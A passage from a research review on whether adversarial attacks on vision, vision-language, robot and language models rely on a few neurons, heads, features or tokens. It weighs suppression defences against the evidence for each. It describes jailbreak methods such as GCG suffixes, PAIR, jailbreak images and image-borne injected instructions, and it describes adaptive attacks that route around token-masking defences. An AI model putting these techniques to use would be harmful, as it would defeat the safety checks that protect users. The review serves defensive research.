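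The share of these "adversarial" neurons was low in the first three layers. With the top 2% as the cut-off, it rose to 30–40% in the middle layers and 60–70% in the later ones, then fell sharply at the end. The paper is unclear about whether these are shares of a whole layer or only of its top-ranked neurons. Either way, an attack that begins with a few neurons involves many more in the later layers.

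Islam and colleagues' defence, NeuroShield-ViT, multiplies the activations of the adversarial neurons by a number α between 0 and 0.5. When they applied it only to the first layer, accuracy under attack was high, and adding more layers changed little. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed near zero until they had included most of the network. Weakening neurons only in the late layers doesn't work because the error has already spread to too many of them.

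### A large recovery without a control

Islam and colleagues chose the neurons using 50 pairs of clean and attacked images and set α to 0.1. They tested four vision transformers on 200 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The DeiT models in the table are vision transformers from a different family. FGSM is the single-step gradient attack.

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | IGO |
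|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 88.0% → 85.7% | 68.0% → 72.3% | 11.7% → 71.3% | 0.0% → 71.6% |
| ViT-S | 81.5% → 71.0% | 54.2% → 53.2% | 1.0% → 33.0% | 0.0% → 24.0% |
| DeiT-B | 79.0% → 72.7% | 68.0% → 68.0% | 10.0% → 52.3% | 2.4% → 64.3% |
| DeiT-S | 84.7% → 78.1% | 62.0% → 62.0% | 6.2% → 60.4% | 0.0% → 62.7% |

The gains against PGD and IGO are much larger than DeepCloak's. The neurons also seem largely unrelated to particular classes. When Islam and colleagues chose them using Imagenette, which has only ten classes, and tested the defence on the 100-class set, ViT-B still scored 60.0% under PGD and 71.0% under IGO.

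But they don't report weakening the same number of randomly chosen neurons, so the results don't show that the attack depended on these particular neurons. PGD and IGO fit a perturbation closely to one network over many steps, so any change to the network may stop the perturbation from working, even if its effect doesn't depend on a few neurons.

NeuroShield-ViT was also compared with randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over copies of the image with random noise added and doesn't select any neurons. Smoothing raised ViT-B's accuracy under IGO from 0% to 45.8%, nearly two-thirds of what NeuroShield-ViT achieved. Much of NeuroShield-ViT's recovery may therefore come from disturbing the attack in any way. The remaining 26 points might reflect its choice of neurons, but adding noise to the image differs enough from weakening neurons inside the network that only a control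 that weakens random neurons could settle the question.

The results for FGSM also fit this explanation. This attack takes one coarse step and isn't finely adjusted to the network, so a small change to the network should disrupt it less. NeuroShield-ViT made no difference against FGSM on two of the models and almost none on a third. On ViT-B the gain was 4.3 points, which is small for a test on 200 images. Islam and colleagues offer two other explanations. FGSM may barely affect the neurons the defence targets, or the defence may hide useful gradients from the attacker without making the network more robust.

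Hidden gradients would be a serious problem, because an attacker can often work around them. Islam and colleagues don't report an attack on the network with NeuroShield-ViT in place. They acknowledge that a fixed list of neurons may not suit new kinds of attack. They also report that their defence beats adversarial training by a wide margin, but this comparison is weak evidence, because they used only 200 pairs of images for adversarial training.

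### Turning units down or off

Islam and colleagues varied the strength of the defence on ViT-B, and found that deleting neurons completely (α = 0) was sometimes much worse than halving their activity (α = 0.5) and sometimes much better. These are some of the accuracies they measured:

| Share of the image pairs used to choose neurons | Top-ranked neurons considered | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
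|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 54% | 48% | 16% |
| 5% | 2% | 67% | 68% | 67% | 45% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 61% | 65% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 2% | 28% | 45% | 60% | 74% |

Whether deleting or halving the selected neurons works better depends on how many the method selects. With a few image pairs and a strict cut-off, it selects few neurons, and halving them is too weak: accuracy was 16%, compared with 65% for deletion. With more pairs and a looser cut-off, it selects many more, including many that the network needs. Deleting them all left accuracy at 28%, while halving them gave 74%, the best result in all the tests.

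A simple example shows how halving can beat both deleting the neurons and leaving them alone. Suppose a classifier is right whenever its score is above zero, and the same selected neurons mislead it on image A but help it on image B:

| Image | Score from other neurons | Score from selected neurons | Total, unchanged | Total, halved | Total, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −6 | −2 | +1 | +4 |
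| B | −2 | +5 | +3 | +0.5 | −2 |

Without a defence, the classifier gets A wrong. Deleting the selected neurons corrects A but makes the classifier get B wrong, while halving their activations gets both right. The same list of neurons has to be used for both kinds of image, so the best value of α is a compromise between them. That value has to be tuned, and the best one against one attack may not suit another.

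### Repairing units instead of removing them

If disturbed units contain useful evidence, a defender might do better to correct them than to remove them. Borkar and colleagues did this with small networks they call feature regeneration units. Each network receives the outputs of the most vulnerable half of a layer's filters and learns to restore them to a form the classifier can use. They trained these networks on clean and attacked images, placed them after at most six layers, and left the original classifier unchanged.

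On the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set, this defence raised CaffeNet's accuracy under a universal attack from 10.9% to 54.2%, compared with 56.4% on clean images without the defence. ResNet-152's accuracy rose from 27.0% to 76.1%, compared with 79% on clean images. The units were trained on one kind of universal attack but also worked well against six others.

Borkar and colleagues also let the attacker see the defence. A universal perturbation eventually changed the plain CaffeNet's answer on 90% of images. The attacker never got beyond 42% against a defended version that had also trained on attacks aimed at the defence, even after 600 passes of optimisation. This is a much better test than most of the others here, but it covers only universal perturbations, and an attacker who can compute a new perturbation for each image has far more freedom.

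Another option is to train the network so that its sensitive units change less in the first place. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training for every difference between a channel's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version. They tried it on different sets of channels in the later layers of VGG-16:

| Channels with a penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
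| None | 85.1% | 37.4% |
| A random 10% | 83.5% | 35.5% |
| All | 85.2% | 37.9% |
| The most sensitive 10% | 86.0% | 39.6% |

Penalising the sensitive channels worked better than penalising all of them, and penalising random ones did harm. The choice of channels therefore matters, though the gain is only about two points. Unlike deletion, penalising the sensitive channels slightly improved clean accuracy.

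Kim, Cho and colleagues make the most direct case against deletion in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that the activations responsible for an error still contain clues to the right answer, which deletion would discard. Their method adds two small networks to a classifier during adversarial training. The first scores each activation and uses the scores to split the layer into a robust part, from which an extra classifier should be able to predict the right label, and a non-robust part, which points to the most likely wrong label. The second network adjusts the non-robust part until it also supports the right label. The classifier then continues with the sum of the two parts.

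They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The table includes two earlier methods, CAS and CIFS, which suppress channels that don't help the network reach the right answer.

| Method, all with adversarial training | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 44.1% |
| CIFS | 43.9% |
| CAS | 44.2% |
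| Split the layer and delete the non-robust part | 45.0% |
| Adjust the whole layer without splitting it | 45.5% |
| Split the layer and adjust the non-robust part | 46.4% |

Kim and colleagues also tested the full model by passing on only one part of the layer at a time. With the non-robust part alone, the model classified 28.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. After adjustment, this rose to 44.5%, nearly as high as with the robust part alone. The disturbed activations therefore seem to contain a good deal of useful information about the right answer.

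Keeping the non-robust part helps only slightly in practice, however. Adjusting it gained 1.4 points over deleting it, and the full method lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 81.5%. Kim and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy fell because clean images contain no malicious activations, so the method sometimes alters useful ones.

The results for CAS also show that a method that suppresses channels can look much more effective under one attack than another. CAS raised accuracy by six points under Carlini and Wagner's attack, from 47.4% to 53.5%, but by only 0.1 points under AutoAttack.

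## Does suppressing tokens, heads or features protect vision-language and robot models?

Vision-language models process both pictures and text, and an attacker can mislead some of them by writing a word on a picture. This is called a typographic attack. For example, CLIP labels a photograph of a cat as a goose when the word "Goose" is written on it (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*). There is good evidence that typographic attacks work largely through a small share of CLIP's attention heads. The evidence is weaker for optimised perturbations, where removing a few features often stops an existing attack but new ones remain possible.

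### The heads that read

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar outputs. It classifies a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest match. The image encoder is a vision transformer with an extra token, called the class token. Attention heads copy information from the picture's patches to this token, and CLIP compares the resulting summary with the phrases.

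In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where written words enter this summary. At each layer, they trained two probes on the class token, one to identify the object and one to identify the word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer, while the word probe did poorly in the early layers, then improved sharply in the second half of the network to above 99% accuracy. Attention layers accounted for this improvement, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible.

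They added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head directed the class token's attention. A head's typographic attention score is

T = Σₓ (attention to patches with text / attention to all patches)

where the sum runs over the photographs. For example, a head might put half of its attention on the class token itself, 0.4 on the text and 0.1 on the rest of the picture. That photograph adds 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to the head's score. In the smallest model, only a few heads had unusually high scores, all of them in the second half of the network.

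Hufe and colleagues then tested the heads in order, starting with the highest score:

1. Disable the head by setting what it writes to the class token to zero.
2. If this doesn't improve accuracy on pictures with added text, switch the head back on and try the next one. Stop after ten such failures in a row.
3. If it does improve accuracy, check the total loss on clean pictures. Keep the head disabled if the loss is under one percentage point. Otherwise, switch it back on and stop.

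The table shows results for five sizes of CLIP on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The last column is for a simpler defence, which finds text with a separate detector and blurs it.

| Model | Heads disabled | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with added text | With the text blurred instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 (10.1%) | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
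| ViT-H | 24 of 384 (6.2%) | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 (6.0%) | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 (4.5%) | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

Disabling at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy under attack by up to 22.06 points and recovered 60–73% of the accuracy lost to the added text. Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using computer-generated text, but disabling them also raised accuracy on real photographs of objects carrying handwritten notes by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and dataset. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, added text lowered accuracy on one dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and disabling the heads raised it to 81.4%.

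They don't report the effect of disabling the same number of random heads, but they did vary how much attention the chosen heads gave to the image. Each head's attention adds up to 1, so shifting more onto the class token leaves less for the image patches. The attack weakened as they did this and strengthened when they shifted attention back to the patches. This is better evidence of a causal role than a single deletion.

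### What the model loses

The loss on clean pictures is small partly because recognising objects rarely requires reading. Disabling the heads lowered accuracy on a word-recognition test by about 9 to 30 points. ViT-B's accuracy at picking the right word from a short list fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend their method only where the risk from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

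Blurring the text worked better than disabling heads on all five models, and it changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. The head experiments are therefore more useful as evidence of where the attack acts than as a defence. Disabling heads is still more practical in one way, because the defender does it only once, while blurring requires running a text detector on every picture.

Disabling these heads protects only the class token, and many larger vision-language models also use the patch tokens, which may still carry the word. However, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) adjusted attention in the text-reading parts of several such models' image encoders, which helped the models answer questions more accurately about pictures with misleading text.

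Hufe and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, arguing that an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text. An attacker could still try many words, fonts and positions against the defended model and keep whichever works best.

### Other ways to find the reading pathway

Liu and colleagues found text-reading heads without using class labels. They trained a sparse dictionary, similar to an SAE, on the output of each head in the last fifth of the network. They then scored the heads by how much a dictionary feature's activity depends on patches that contain text, and by how much the pictures that activate the feature resemble one another. Pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, while those that activate a feature for a printed word may share only the text.

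The two scores largely agreed in the late layers, where heads whose features responded to dissimilar pictures also tended to depend on text. Because the first score doesn't use the location of the text, this agreement supports the idea that reading and recognising objects are partly separate inside CLIP.

Liu and colleagues then redirected the selected heads' attention from the patches to the class token. The table shows accuracy averaged over five models on three sets of photographs that contain handwritten notes. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, does not change the image encoder and instead adds a learned token before the class name in the phrase.

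| Method | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by picture similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| The same heads, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Heads chosen by dependence on text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

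The comparison slightly understates Dyslexify, whose published averages, based on more data, are 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three sets.

Suppressing a head only when its output is much larger than usual for text-free pictures gave up some protection but nearly eliminated the loss of accuracy on clean pictures. On the largest model, that loss fell from 2.9 points to 0.4. This is possible because a head that reads text is mostly inactive when a picture contains none, whereas many of the units that earlier defences deleted from image classifiers are also active on clean pictures.

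Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, suppressed SAE features instead of heads. They picked features in CLIP's last layer that were much more active on pictures with added text, then included others with similar directions. Setting these 495 of 49,152 features (about 1%) to zero raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, from 63% to 67% on PAINT and from 54% to 79% on Disentangling. It lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix did slightly better on two of the three sets. Combining the methods raised accuracy on Disentangling to 88%.

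One experiment found that the attack involves eight heads, and the other found that it involves hundreds of SAE features, but they used different versions of CLIP. The counts may differ partly because a single head can carry many words, while an SAE may use separate features for different words or letter shapes.

### Optimised images and a few critical tokens

An attacker can also optimise a perturbation that makes a vision-language model produce text the attacker chose, such as a link to a malicious website. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether these attacks depend on a few image tokens, which are the lists of numbers that the image encoder passes to the language model. They set a short run of neighbouring tokens to zero, measured how often the attack still worked, and repeated this along the whole sequence.

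When a stretch of tokens was zeroed, the attack worked about as well as before at most positions, but its success rate fell sharply at a few narrow stretches. This happened on Qwen2-VL with a dense perturbation, an adversarial patch and a jailbreak image. It is good evidence that the attacks relied on some tokens much more than others, because zeroing any stretch should have stopped them if they were fragile and needed nearly every token.

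Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the critical tokens could be enough on their own for the attack to succeed. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it leaves all the other attacked tokens in place. The result also doesn't show that the attack is concentrated in a few pixels, because the image encoder mixes information from across the picture before it produces the tokens.

### Finding the tokens without the clean picture

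To build a defence, Zhang and colleagues needed a way to find the critical tokens from the attacked picture alone. An obvious method is to measure how strongly each token affects the probability of the first word of the answer. This can fail if the attacker's text starts with the same word that the model would have used anyway, such as "I". They therefore use

sⱼ = ‖∇ₑⱼ ‖h₁‖₂‖₂

where eⱼ is image token j and h₁ is the model's last internal state before it produces the first word. The score measures how quickly the length of h₁ changes as the token changes. The defence calculates it for every token, sets the highest-scoring 5% to zero, and lets the model answer.

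Zhang and colleagues prove that this ranking roughly matches the one they would get from the gradient of the attacker's entire target text. But the proof assumes that the direction in which h₁ most affects the rest of the text is nearly the same as the direction of h₁ itself. The result depends largely on that assumption, so the experiments are more informative than the proof.

| Attack | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
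|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of injected instruction, Qwen2-VL | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| The same, Phi-3-Vision | 99.1% | 1.6% |
| The same, LLaVA-1.5 | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| Text chosen by the attacker, dense perturbation | 100% | 0.9% |
| Text chosen by the attacker, moving patch | 48.2% | 13.6% |
| Jailbreak image | 82.7% | 0.9% |
| JPS, a jailbreak that changes both picture and text | 99.1% | 10.0% |
| UMK, another jailbreak of this kind | 98.2% | 24.6% |

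The defence was less effective against jailbreaks that also change the text prompt, perhaps because removing image tokens leaves the altered text in place. It was also less effective when the attack's first word matched the model's normal one. In that test, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 30.9% when the researchers ranked tokens by the first word's probability.

The low success rates alone don't show that the defence works by removing the critical tokens. DiffPure, which adds noise to the whole picture and then removes it with an image-generating model, stopped all the instruction and chosen-text attacks without selecting any tokens. These attacks may fail after many kinds of disturbance, like the attacks on vision transformers that random noise partly undid. Zeroing a random 5% of tokens would be a useful control, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one, so their experiment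 with runs of neighbouring tokens is better evidence that the attacks' effect is concentrated in a few tokens.

DiffPure makes small text in pictures unreadable, so zeroing tokens may still be the better choice in practice. But zeroing tokens can also reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues write that their defence causes virtually no loss on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language models, but their appendix shows that Qwen2-VL's score fell from 62.3 to 56.8. Accuracy on a test of recognising very small objects fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. The defence removes 5% of the tokens from every picture, whether or not it has been attacked.

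The appendix also includes two attacks in which the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. In one, the attacker penalises reliance on high-scoring tokens during optimisation. In the other, the attacker applies the defence at every optimisation step and looks for a perturbation that works through the remaining tokens.

| Largest change per pixel | No defence | Ordinary attack | Attack that avoids high scores | Attack with the defence in the loop |
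|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.7% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 19.1% |
| 64/256 | 68.2% | 0.0% | 26.4% | 31.8% |

With the larger limit, removing the critical tokens stopped every ordinary attack but failed against almost a third of the attacks that took the defence into account. The ordinary attacks depended on a small set of tokens, but the attacker could use others. The defence still more than halved the success rate, at least against an attacker who took 1,000 optimisation steps.

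### Turning image tokens down

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, scale image tokens down instead of choosing a fixed share to delete. Their method, DTR, is meant for jailbreaks. It starts with a direction d in the model's activations, the average for 32 harmless text prompts minus the average for 32 harmful ones. It then multiplies each image token by a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights α to minimise

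f(α)·d / ‖d‖ + λ‖f − f(α)‖

where f is the model's activation at the last token and f(α) is the same activation after the weighting. The first term moves the activation towards those of harmful prompts, which the model has learned to refuse. The second keeps it close to where it started, to protect answers to ordinary questions. A few optimisation steps are enough, after which DTR removes the tokens with the lowest weights.

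On a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2, this lowered the success rate of the strongest attack in one benchmark from 56.9% to 15.9%. On a version built on Vicuna, which had less safety training, the rate fell from 80.8% to 9.1%. On MM-Vet, the Llama version kept its recognition score, but its mathematics score fell from 29.2 to 23.8 and its text-reading score fell from 33.4 to 30.6.

On the Vicuna version, DTR lowered the success rate of harmful requests paired with a blank picture from 47.3% to 7.3%. A blank picture contains no perturbation to remove, so DTR's success doesn't show that jailbreaks depend on a few image tokens. DTR may work partly by adjusting the image tokens to push the model towards refusal, much as a learned mask can change a classifier's answer by acting as a new perturbation.

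Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a dilemma, because the tokens that weaken the model's refusals differ from those that carry the picture's meaning. When they deleted the lowest-weighted tokens to approximate an adaptive attack, the model refused more often. When they deleted the highest-weighted tokens instead, it tended to give harmless answers. But they didn't optimise any picture against DTR, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker could escape the dilemma.

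### One feature in a robot's model

A vision-language-action model controls a robot's movements based on camera images and a written instruction. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tried to protect two such models, π0.5 and SmolVLA, from an adversarial patch that makes the robot move wrongly. Each model was tested in simulation on ten tasks, with 500 attempts per condition.

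They trained SAEs on the models' activations during normal operation, then switched the patch on and off and chose the one feature that followed its presence most consistently. They also trained a probe to detect the patch from an earlier layer. Whenever the probe detects it, the defence changes the activation h of every input token to

h − λzd

where z is how active the chosen feature is, d is its direction and λ is the strength of the suppression. With λ = 1 the defence would remove the feature's contribution entirely, but values of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best, so this is attenuation. The table gives the share of tasks that π0.5 completed. In the middle two rows, the patch appears for ten frames at a time.

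| Patch | No suppression | Suppression when the probe detects the patch | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Appears 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| Appears 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |
| Always visible | 12.4% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

At best, the defence raised the success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%, recovering less than a quarter of the success lost to the patch. A perfect detector reached only 29.2% in the same condition, so differences of around three points may be chance, and it is hard to tell whether the defence helped when the patch appeared three times. On SmolVLA, the defence raised the success rate by 1.0 and 1.4 points under attack and lowered it by 4.8 points when there was no patch.

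Horiba and colleagues also suppressed randomly chosen SAE features with the same detector. None worked as well as the selected feature, but suppressing some of them still raised success, so part of the gain may not depend on finding the right feature.

Constant suppression greatly harmed performance even without a patch, so the model uses this feature for its normal work. This may also explain why the defence failed when the patch was always visible. The robot might be able to work without the feature briefly, but not for the whole task. Suppressing a feature also gives no guarantee of protection, unlike some defences that cover parts of the picture.

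### Features that reveal an attack

A defender can also use SAE features only to detect attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) presents SAEgis, a detector of this kind for the model Qwen2.5-VL. SAEgis ranks 32,768 SAE features by how much more strongly and widely they respond to attacked pictures than to clean ones, and keeps the top 256. It then counts how many of these are active in a new picture, averaged over the picture's tokens, and flags the picture if the count is higher than for 98% of clean pictures.

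With features chosen on one dataset and tested on another, a feature-based detector that combined three layers caught 96.2% of attacked pictures on average, and 93.1% of its alarms were correct. A simpler detector, which compares the model's full activations with their averages on clean and attacked pictures, caught nearly all the attacks, but only 71.4% of its alarms were correct. The share of attacks the feature-based detector caught became stable only with at least 128 features, so even the signal for detection was spread over more than a handful of features.

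Which features were useful also depended on the attack. In the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, features chosen with an older attack detected only 35% of the pictures altered by a newer one. Features from the first layer of the image encoder detected 91%. Different attacks seem to change the fine detail of a picture in similar ways but have different effects deeper in the network. A fixed list of features from later layers would therefore be a poor choice for deletion.

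The developers did not test whether deleting the 256 features would stop the attacks. The features that reveal an attack may have little effect on the model's answer, as with Tiwari and colleagues' probe for truth.

### Why a written word may be easier to block

CLIP learned to read during ordinary training, probably because captions often repeat words that appear in pictures. In ViT-B, the head with the highest typographic score attends more to the picture when it contains text. It also does so for some unaltered photographs, in which Hufe and colleagues found watermarks and copyright notices. The attack uses a pathway that already existed for reading. Whichever word, font or position the attacker chooses, the word can mislead CLIP in this way only if CLIP reads it, so blocking the pathway weakens all these attacks.

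An optimised perturbation doesn't have to mean anything. The optimiser follows the gradient through whichever units change the output most, whether few or many. If a defender removes those units, the optimiser follows the gradient through others, as it did when attackers accounted for the token-masking defence. An optimised image might even use the reading heads without containing a readable word. Hufe and colleagues warn that attackers could design images to draw more attention from these heads.

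Horiba and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also tested an ordinary picture of a robot gripper, which they hadn't optimised. It did more harm than the optimised patch, lowering π0.5's success to 4.4% when it appeared ten times. Suppressing one feature when a probe detected it brought success back to 33.6%, recovering more than half of the loss, compared with less than a quarter for the optimised patch. The model may have mistaken the picture for its own gripper, in which case the attack would have worked through a feature that the robot needs. When Horiba and colleagues suppressed the feature constantly in this test, the robot completed none of its tasks.

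## Do adversarial prompts depend on a few tokens?

An image attack can change every pixel slightly, but a text attack can only replace a token or leave it alone. In the jailbreak described at the start, the attacker adds a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, after a harmful request. Deleting the whole suffix would normally stop the attack. It is less obvious whether the suffix depends on only a few of its tokens, and whether a defender could find them.

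### What an optimised suffix is

The best-known way to make a suffix is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG repeatedly replaces tokens in the suffix, guided by the model's gradient, to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A chatbot that begins with a word like "Sure" often goes on to answer the request. GCG doesn't select for readable text, so the finished suffix usually looks like gibberish.

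Suffixes vary in how many requests they work on. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, collected 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2, a small chatbot from Google. Each had been optimised for a single request. When tested on 741 harmful requests, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

### Pruning a suffix

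*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) combines GCG with a learned mask to find out how many of a suffix's tokens an attack uses. The mask is trained with a penalty for each token it keeps. The program removes tokens whose mask values fall below a threshold, but restores them if the agreeing answer becomes less likely.

The experiment used 50 harmful requests and three chatbots, with suffixes of 20 and 30 tokens. The success rates are for ordinary GCG first, then for GCG with pruning.

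| Model | Pruned from 20 tokens | Success | Pruned from 30 tokens | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.8% | 58% → 68% | 9.9% | 64% → 62% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.4% | 98% → 96% | 2.1% | 100% → 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.2% | 74% → 66% | 10.5% | 80% → 76% |
| Average | 4.1% | 77% → 77% | 7.5% | 81% → 78% |

On average, the program removed less than one token from the shorter suffixes and about two from the longer ones. With only 50 requests, the changes in success rate could easily be due to chance. The largest reduction was 40%, from 30 tokens to 18. For two improved versions of GCG, the average reduction was between 1.5% and 4.5%. Punctuation marks and words such as "the" tended to get low mask values, while words with more meaning got higher ones.

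Most of the tokens therefore contribute to the attack. The experiment doesn't show that each one is necessary, because the program keeps any token whose removal weakens the attack even slightly. The program also continues to optimise the remaining tokens, which can partly compensate for those it removes. This should make tokens easier to remove, yet the program could remove only a few.

However, an attack doesn't need a long suffix. GCG succeeded about as often with 20 tokens as with 30. When given 30 tokens, GCG seems to spread the attack's effect over nearly all of them, much as an attack with an L-infinity limit uses every pixel it is allowed to change.

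### Damaging a suffix at random

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly changed characters in GCG suffixes that had worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. Changing 10% of the characters could reduce the success rate to below 1%.

Random changes are a useful test because they don't target any particular token. If an attack depended on one or two tokens, random changes would often miss them. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens of five characters each, close to the average length in these experiments, and the attack fails if any of the tokens it needs is changed. A defender then replaces ten of the 100 characters at random.

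| Tokens the attack needs | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 7 | 1% |

A fall from 98% to 1% would require the attack to depend on about seven of its 20 tokens. In this example, changing 10% of the characters does more damage than it seems to, because it alters about eight of the tokens.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how quickly suffixes stop working as the number of changed characters, k, goes up. For GCG on Llama 2, the success rate was roughly

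0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The formula gives attack success rates of 31% with no changes, 21% after one, 11% after three and 4% after six. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that suffixes often rely on a small subset of critical characters, but their formula suggests that the subset is not small. They assume that each random change has the same chance p of hitting a critical character, so an attack survives k changes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. This matches the formula's decay rate, e^(−0.376k), if p is about 0.31. Nearly a third of the characters would then be critical, and changing any one of them would break the attack.

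Together, the pruning experiment and the random changes show that most tokens contribute to the attack and that damage to almost any part of the suffix can stop it. The attack is therefore fragile, but it doesn't depend on only a few tokens. The attack on the earlier classifier with 100 equal pixels was similar, since restoring any six pixels stopped it.

### Using fragility as a defence

SmoothLLM, the defence that Robey and colleagues built on this finding, makes several copies of a prompt and changes random characters in each, without looking for critical tokens. The model answers every copy. SmoothLLM then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful and returns one that agrees with the majority.

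Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothLLM again in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, this time against GCG and PAIR. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request in fluent English until the chatbot answers it. Each cell shows the result without SmoothLLM and then with it. The last column is the chatbot's accuracy on a test of following harmless instructions.

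| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 95.2% → 8.6% | 98% → 52% | 38.1% → 19.8% |
| Llama 2 | 49.4% → 0.8% | 12% → 6% | 36.6% → 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4% → 12.0% | 32% → 24% | 61.6% → 31.3% |

SmoothLLM stopped most of the suffixes on the two older models but only about four in ten of those that worked on Qwen2.5, so not every optimised suffix is fragile. It also roughly halved the models' accuracy on ordinary instructions. Robey and colleagues found a smaller drop when they changed only 5% of the characters, with Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, falling from 76.7% to 70.3%.

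Fluent jailbreaks survive random changes better because they depend on the prompt's meaning, which is usually still clear after a few typing errors. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also found that as they changed more characters, PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher.

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so a filter that rejects unnatural text can also block them. In Lin and colleagues' tests, such a filter stopped every GCG attack on the three models and lowered accuracy on ordinary instructions by less than one point. But it hardly affected PAIR, which still succeeded 96% of the time on Vicuna. Erase-and-check, which deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains, cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna to 6%, but it reduced accuracy about as much as SmoothLLM did.

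These were static attacks. Robey and colleagues also optimised suffixes against a simplified version of SmoothLLM that has usable gradients, but these worked no better against the real defence than ordinary suffixes. Fluent attacks gained a little from adapting to the defence. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 52% to 60% when it had access to the defended model's answers.

### Where the suffix acts

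An attack spread over many tokens could still act through a small part of the network. Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for such a part among the template tokens, the fixed markers that chat software puts around each message. The last few of these come after the suffix and mark where the model's answer should begin.

One experiment took 1,000 successful jailbreaks on Gemma 2 and blocked attention from chosen positions to the adversarial suffix in every layer, so that the model couldn't copy information from the suffix to those positions. Blocking attention from the last template tokens made the attack fail almost every time, while blocking it from the opening words of the answer made the attack fail only occasionally.

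This result partly follows from how the model works. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last template token, so if the suffix can't affect the template tokens, it can't affect that word either. A chatbot that begins with a refusal will usually continue to refuse. To rule out the first word as the whole explanation, Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the answer to start with "Sure" or with meaningless tokens, and blocking attention to the template tokens still stopped nearly every attack. They then supplied a whole opening phrase in which the model agreed to help. For most suffixes, blocking still stopped more than 60% of the attacks, even though the rest of the answer could attend to the suffix directly.

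They also tested whether activity at the template tokens is enough for an attack to succeed. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests, then copied the attention heads' outputs at the template tokens from each successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Also copying the outputs at the first few answer tokens raised the success rate slightly. The copied outputs carry information from everything the template tokens attended to, including the request, so this shows where the attack acts but not which suffix tokens it needs.

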